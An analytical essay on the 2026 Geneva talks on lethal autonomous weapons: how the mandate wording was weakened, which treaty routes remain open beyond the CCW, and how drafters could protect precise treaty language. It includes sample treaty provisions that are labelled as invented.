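Britain did not join the 50-state call. It wanted to keep the consensus reached in September, and two EU diplomats told Politico that it resisted binding rules, as did South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). In September it had asked for more sessions each year and for subgroups on legal and technical questions, but Panama had suggested that a group with no mandate to negotiate should meet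 for five days at most. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, according to the United Nations transcript of the September meeting.

Peru's ambassador chaired the committee that handled the mandate and had to find a compromise. Peru was one of 44 states behind a joint paper on moving to negotiations (United Nations, 2025), but the ambassador had promised to run the committee impartially.

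Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the mandate changed during the week:

| When | Wording under discussion | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The content of the rules |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Whether to negotiate, and what |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" | Whether there would be any new rules |
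| Friday night | Binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | Which provisions would bind |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Whether any of it would bind |
| 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument | Whether any of it would bind, and whether it would prohibit anything |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, redrafting the content would not have helped, and Russia gave only its consent to more meetings in return for the concessions made on Friday night.

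The parties agreed that experts will work through 2027 and 2028, draft provisions, and recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also praised it but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

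### What "elaborate" leaves open

The new mandate improves on the previous one. Since 2023 the group's task had been to "consider and formulate" a set of elements (United Nations, 2025), and it now has to work out a whole instrument. But the final version of the mandate is weaker than the draft on the screen at 2:00 on Saturday, because a text that prohibits nothing would satisfy it.

The word "instrument" weakened the Geneva mandate more than the word "elaborate" did. A mandate to "elaborate" a convention can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted the binding treaty that the committee had written. The Geneva mandate instead refers to "an instrument", which could be a protocol, a declaration, a handbook of good practice or a mixture.

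A mandate to "negotiate a protocol" would have settled that the text was to be law. Leaving that open affects the wording of individual clauses. In September the text lost its paragraph on transfers because some delegations objected that "shall" belongs only in treaties. They can raise the same objection to every "shall" proposed before the end of 2028. The group may then soften a clause because the text might not be binding, and later decide to make the text binding after the precise wording has been lost.

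Drafters can reduce this risk by writing the text as a protocol from the start, with a note listing what each "shall" would become if the parties chose a declaration. States could still choose the weaker form, but the stronger verbs would stay in the text until the parties decided which form to adopt.

Even with the lost wording, a group mandated to negotiate a protocol would have worked by consensus, so Russia could still have vetoed the finished text. Supporters of the compromise can fairly argue that a better mandate might have produced an equally empty treaty. But Russia and the United States firmly resisted that mandate, which suggests they thought it would make a difference.

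### Staying in the CCW

The CCW's main attraction is its membership, which includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, but its recent record is poor. In December 2021 its consensus rule blocked a move to binding rules, which the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel opposed, according to Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*. The Guardian's report on the 2026 conference, relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), stated that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That omits the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which deals mainly with clearing up after conflict.

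States might get round a blocked mandate by using Article 8 of the convention, a little-used provision that lets any party propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General. The Secretary-General asks the other parties for their views and, if a majority (at least 65 parties) agrees, convenes a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommends this route, and Panama raised it in September. According to the briefing, 66 parties were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, one more than the majority required.

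Article 8 has two weaknesses that the briefing does not mention. The conference has to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore start negotiations, but one state might still be able to block the protocol's adoption. The article also refers to protocols on further "categories" of weapons, so an opponent could cite Rosert and Sauer's point that autonomy is a function to argue that the procedure does not apply. Even so, such a conference would produce a complete draft with a public record, which its supporters could take elsewhere.

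### Leaving, as states did for mines and cluster munitions

The Ottawa Convention began in October 1996, five months after the CCW's parties had agreed on their weak mines protocol, when Canada invited governments to Ottawa and challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Austria wrote the first draft, and Norway hosted the final talks in September 1997. Governments had to endorse the aim of a ban before they could take full part in those talks, and two-thirds of them could outvote the rest.

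At those talks, the United States demanded an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and a definition that excluded the anti-personnel mines it packs together with anti-vehicle mines. Under a consensus rule, the conference would have had to accept some of these demands or fail. The conference refused them, the United States stayed out, and 122 states signed the treaty that December.

Ten years later the same thing happened with cluster munitions. Before the CCW's review conference of November 2006, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch reproduces their paper under the title *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. Four of the six are in the seven-state group of 2026. The conference agreed only to more discussion, so Norway announced its own process, and 107 states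 adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin about 18 months later.

The absent powers still had some influence on the treaty after the drafters left. The United States did not attend in Dublin, but its allies wanted to keep fighting beside it and obtained an article that allows parties to take part in joint operations with states that use cluster munitions. Allies would demand the same for autonomous weapons. For example, a Belgian officer in a joint headquarters might help plan an attack in which American forces launch a munition that Belgium had promised not to use.

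Both processes needed a government willing to host the talks, write a draft and announce a date. They also needed supporters who were prepared to leave the existing forum, and that willingness is weaker in 2026 than it appears from the totals. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the subject out of the CCW, saying that separate forums would deepen divisions. India and South Korea also opposed splitting the work, and Russia called other forums counterproductive.

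### Using the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by vote, and 163 states backed its resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026. Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty does, so that figure does not predict how many states would join one. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, but only about 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the existing text.

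The UN General Assembly can convene a conference with its own voting rules. In 2017 one such conference adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, while every nuclear-armed state stayed away. The wording was as strict as the treaty's supporters wanted, but it binds none of those states.

In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. But negotiators had already softened the text in the hope of reaching consensus. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty should therefore settle the voting rule before they start drafting. If they seek consensus until 2028 and then call a vote, they will be voting on a text that Russia and the United States helped to weaken.

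The United States has also become more hostile to this forum. In 2024 it voted for a resolution on military uses of artificial intelligence. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, and warned of a slide towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### A general treaty first, details later

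States could also agree on a general treaty now and add exact limits later in protocols or annexes, following the model of the ozone agreements. The parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 can tighten its limits on listed chemicals by a special majority vote that binds all of them, without a new round of ratification.

The climate agreements are less encouraging, because they show that a state that wants to look cooperative can join the general part of a framework and decline everything that would constrain it. The United States ratified the general convention of 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which contained the numerical limits. The CCW is itself a framework of this type, so delegates in November struggled to see what a "framework protocol" beneath it would be.

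A framework is more useful if its general part contains duties that apply even without numerical limits. The general part could define an autonomous weapon, require a named officer to set and record an area and an end time before each launch, and leave those limits to an annex. A party that never accepted the annex would still have to keep records that investigators could examine.

| Route | Gain in precision | Major powers |
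|---|---|---|
| CCW by consensus | Small, since any party can refuse a limit | In the room, and free to decline the protocol |
| Independent conference | Large, if two-thirds can decide | The United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out; China, India and Israel probably would |
| General Assembly conference | Large, if the voting rule comes first | Invited, but likely to stay away or vote against |
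| General treaty with later annexes | Small at first, larger for states that accept the annexes | Some might join the general part |

### Safeguards inside the text

Precise wording can still lose its meaning after signature. States can protect it by deciding in advance who may change, qualify or interpret it.

Definitions belong in an article of the treaty, where changing them requires a full amendment. If the definition of an autonomous weapon sat in an annex with a simpler procedure, a group of parties could change it to exempt a new drone from every duty in the treaty. Numbers and technical lists are better suited to an annex because they go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes, and in 2019 its parties added the Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's lists, less than two years after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England. A simplified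 procedure can loosen limits as easily as it tightens them, so the treaty should allow it only for changes that tighten them.

The treaty should also bar reservations. States may attach them unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The CCW does not forbid reservations, so the United States could qualify its acceptance of the rules on incendiary weapons. The conventions on mines and cluster munitions both prohibit them. Such a ban does not stop a government from issuing a statement of understanding like Türkiye's in September. The Law of the Sea Convention deals with this by permitting declarations only if they do not claim to change the legal effect of its provisions.

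Negotiators who agree on what a vague term means should put that meaning in the treaty. The 1976 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon covers techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. Its negotiators agreed that "widespread" meant an area of several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant months, or about a season. But they left these precise definitions in a separate set of understandings, which carry less authority than the treaty text. A treaty can avoid this problem by stating that such understandings are an integral part of it.

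Regular meetings give the parties a chance to object before a bad practice becomes an accepted interpretation of the treaty, provided the subject stays on the agenda. In the United Nations' *Working Paper on Incendiary Weapons* (2024), nine states complained that the CCW's annual meetings no longer reserved any time for the incendiary weapons protocol. A treaty can require the subject to be on the agenda, so that removing it requires an amendment.

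A treaty also needs a body that can settle disputes about what its words mean. When states drafted the CCW, Belgium, France, West Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands proposed a consultative committee of experts, according to the United Nations record of the conference, but the adopted convention has none. A new treaty could let its meeting of parties decide by a two-thirds vote, as the chemical weapons treaty does, or let parties go to the International Court of Justice. The Gambia sued Myanmar under such a clause in the Genocide Convention, although Myanmar had not directly injured it, and in November 2026 the court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, as Ziegler noted. The United States and China excluded that clause by reservation when they joined, so a new treaty would need the ban on reservations to protect the right to go to court.

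The provisions below are invented:

> (1) No party may make a reservation. A declaration or statement of understanding does not change the legal effect of this treaty. (2) The agreed understandings in Annex II are an integral part of this treaty. (3) The Meeting of the Parties may reduce the maximum areas and times in Annex I by a two-thirds vote. A reduction binds every party after twelve months. Only an amendment may increase these maximums. (4) The Meeting of the Parties shall examine compliance every year and may decide the meaning of a disputed term by a two-thirds vote.

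The third and fourth paragraphs would deter governments that expect to be outvoted, including smaller ones. A weaker version would let a party reject a reduction within the twelve months if it published its reasons. The parties would then have different limits, but each would know which limits applied to the others.

### Whether to go ahead without the main producers

The best argument for a weak treaty that includes every state is that people need protection from the armies that actually use autonomous weapons. Suppose the parties to a strict treaty carried out 20% of the world's attacks with these weapons, and the treaty prevented 80% of the wrongful ones among them. If the same share of attacks were wrongful everywhere, the treaty would prevent 16% of wrongful attacks worldwide. A weak treaty that bound every state would do better if it prevented more than 16%. A strict treaty that covers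 only states without the weapons prevents almost nothing at first, and it may not last, as the withdrawals from the mine ban showed.

A loose treaty may prevent nothing, because each army would call its existing practice "appropriate" and cite the treaty as approval. Softer wording also does not reliably bring in the major powers. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit signed a declaration on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories. If the United States and China will not sign general principles, negotiators who give up a time limit to attract them may still not get their signatures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* advises middle powers not to worry about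 how much those two countries take part in the summits.

A strict treaty can also influence states outside it. Banks and manufacturers in member countries may stop supporting a banned weapon, and allies may ask awkward questions before a joint operation. The 44 states behind the 2025 paper include France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, which all have large arms industries, so a treaty with those members would affect weapons that companies are building now. It is doubtful that France and Germany would join a treaty the United States rejects, given how quickly both moved away from a protocol in November.

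The stricter treaty is the better choice if such a group will join it, mainly because states can have both treaties, as they do for mines. The experts can go on working in Geneva until 2028 while willing governments prepare a stricter draft elsewhere, with a voting rule and a date for signature. India and others would call this fragmentation, and two texts with different definitions would cause trouble, so the stricter draft should start from the September definition. Its supporters would also have an alternative the next time a delegation asks them to give up a word in late-night talks.
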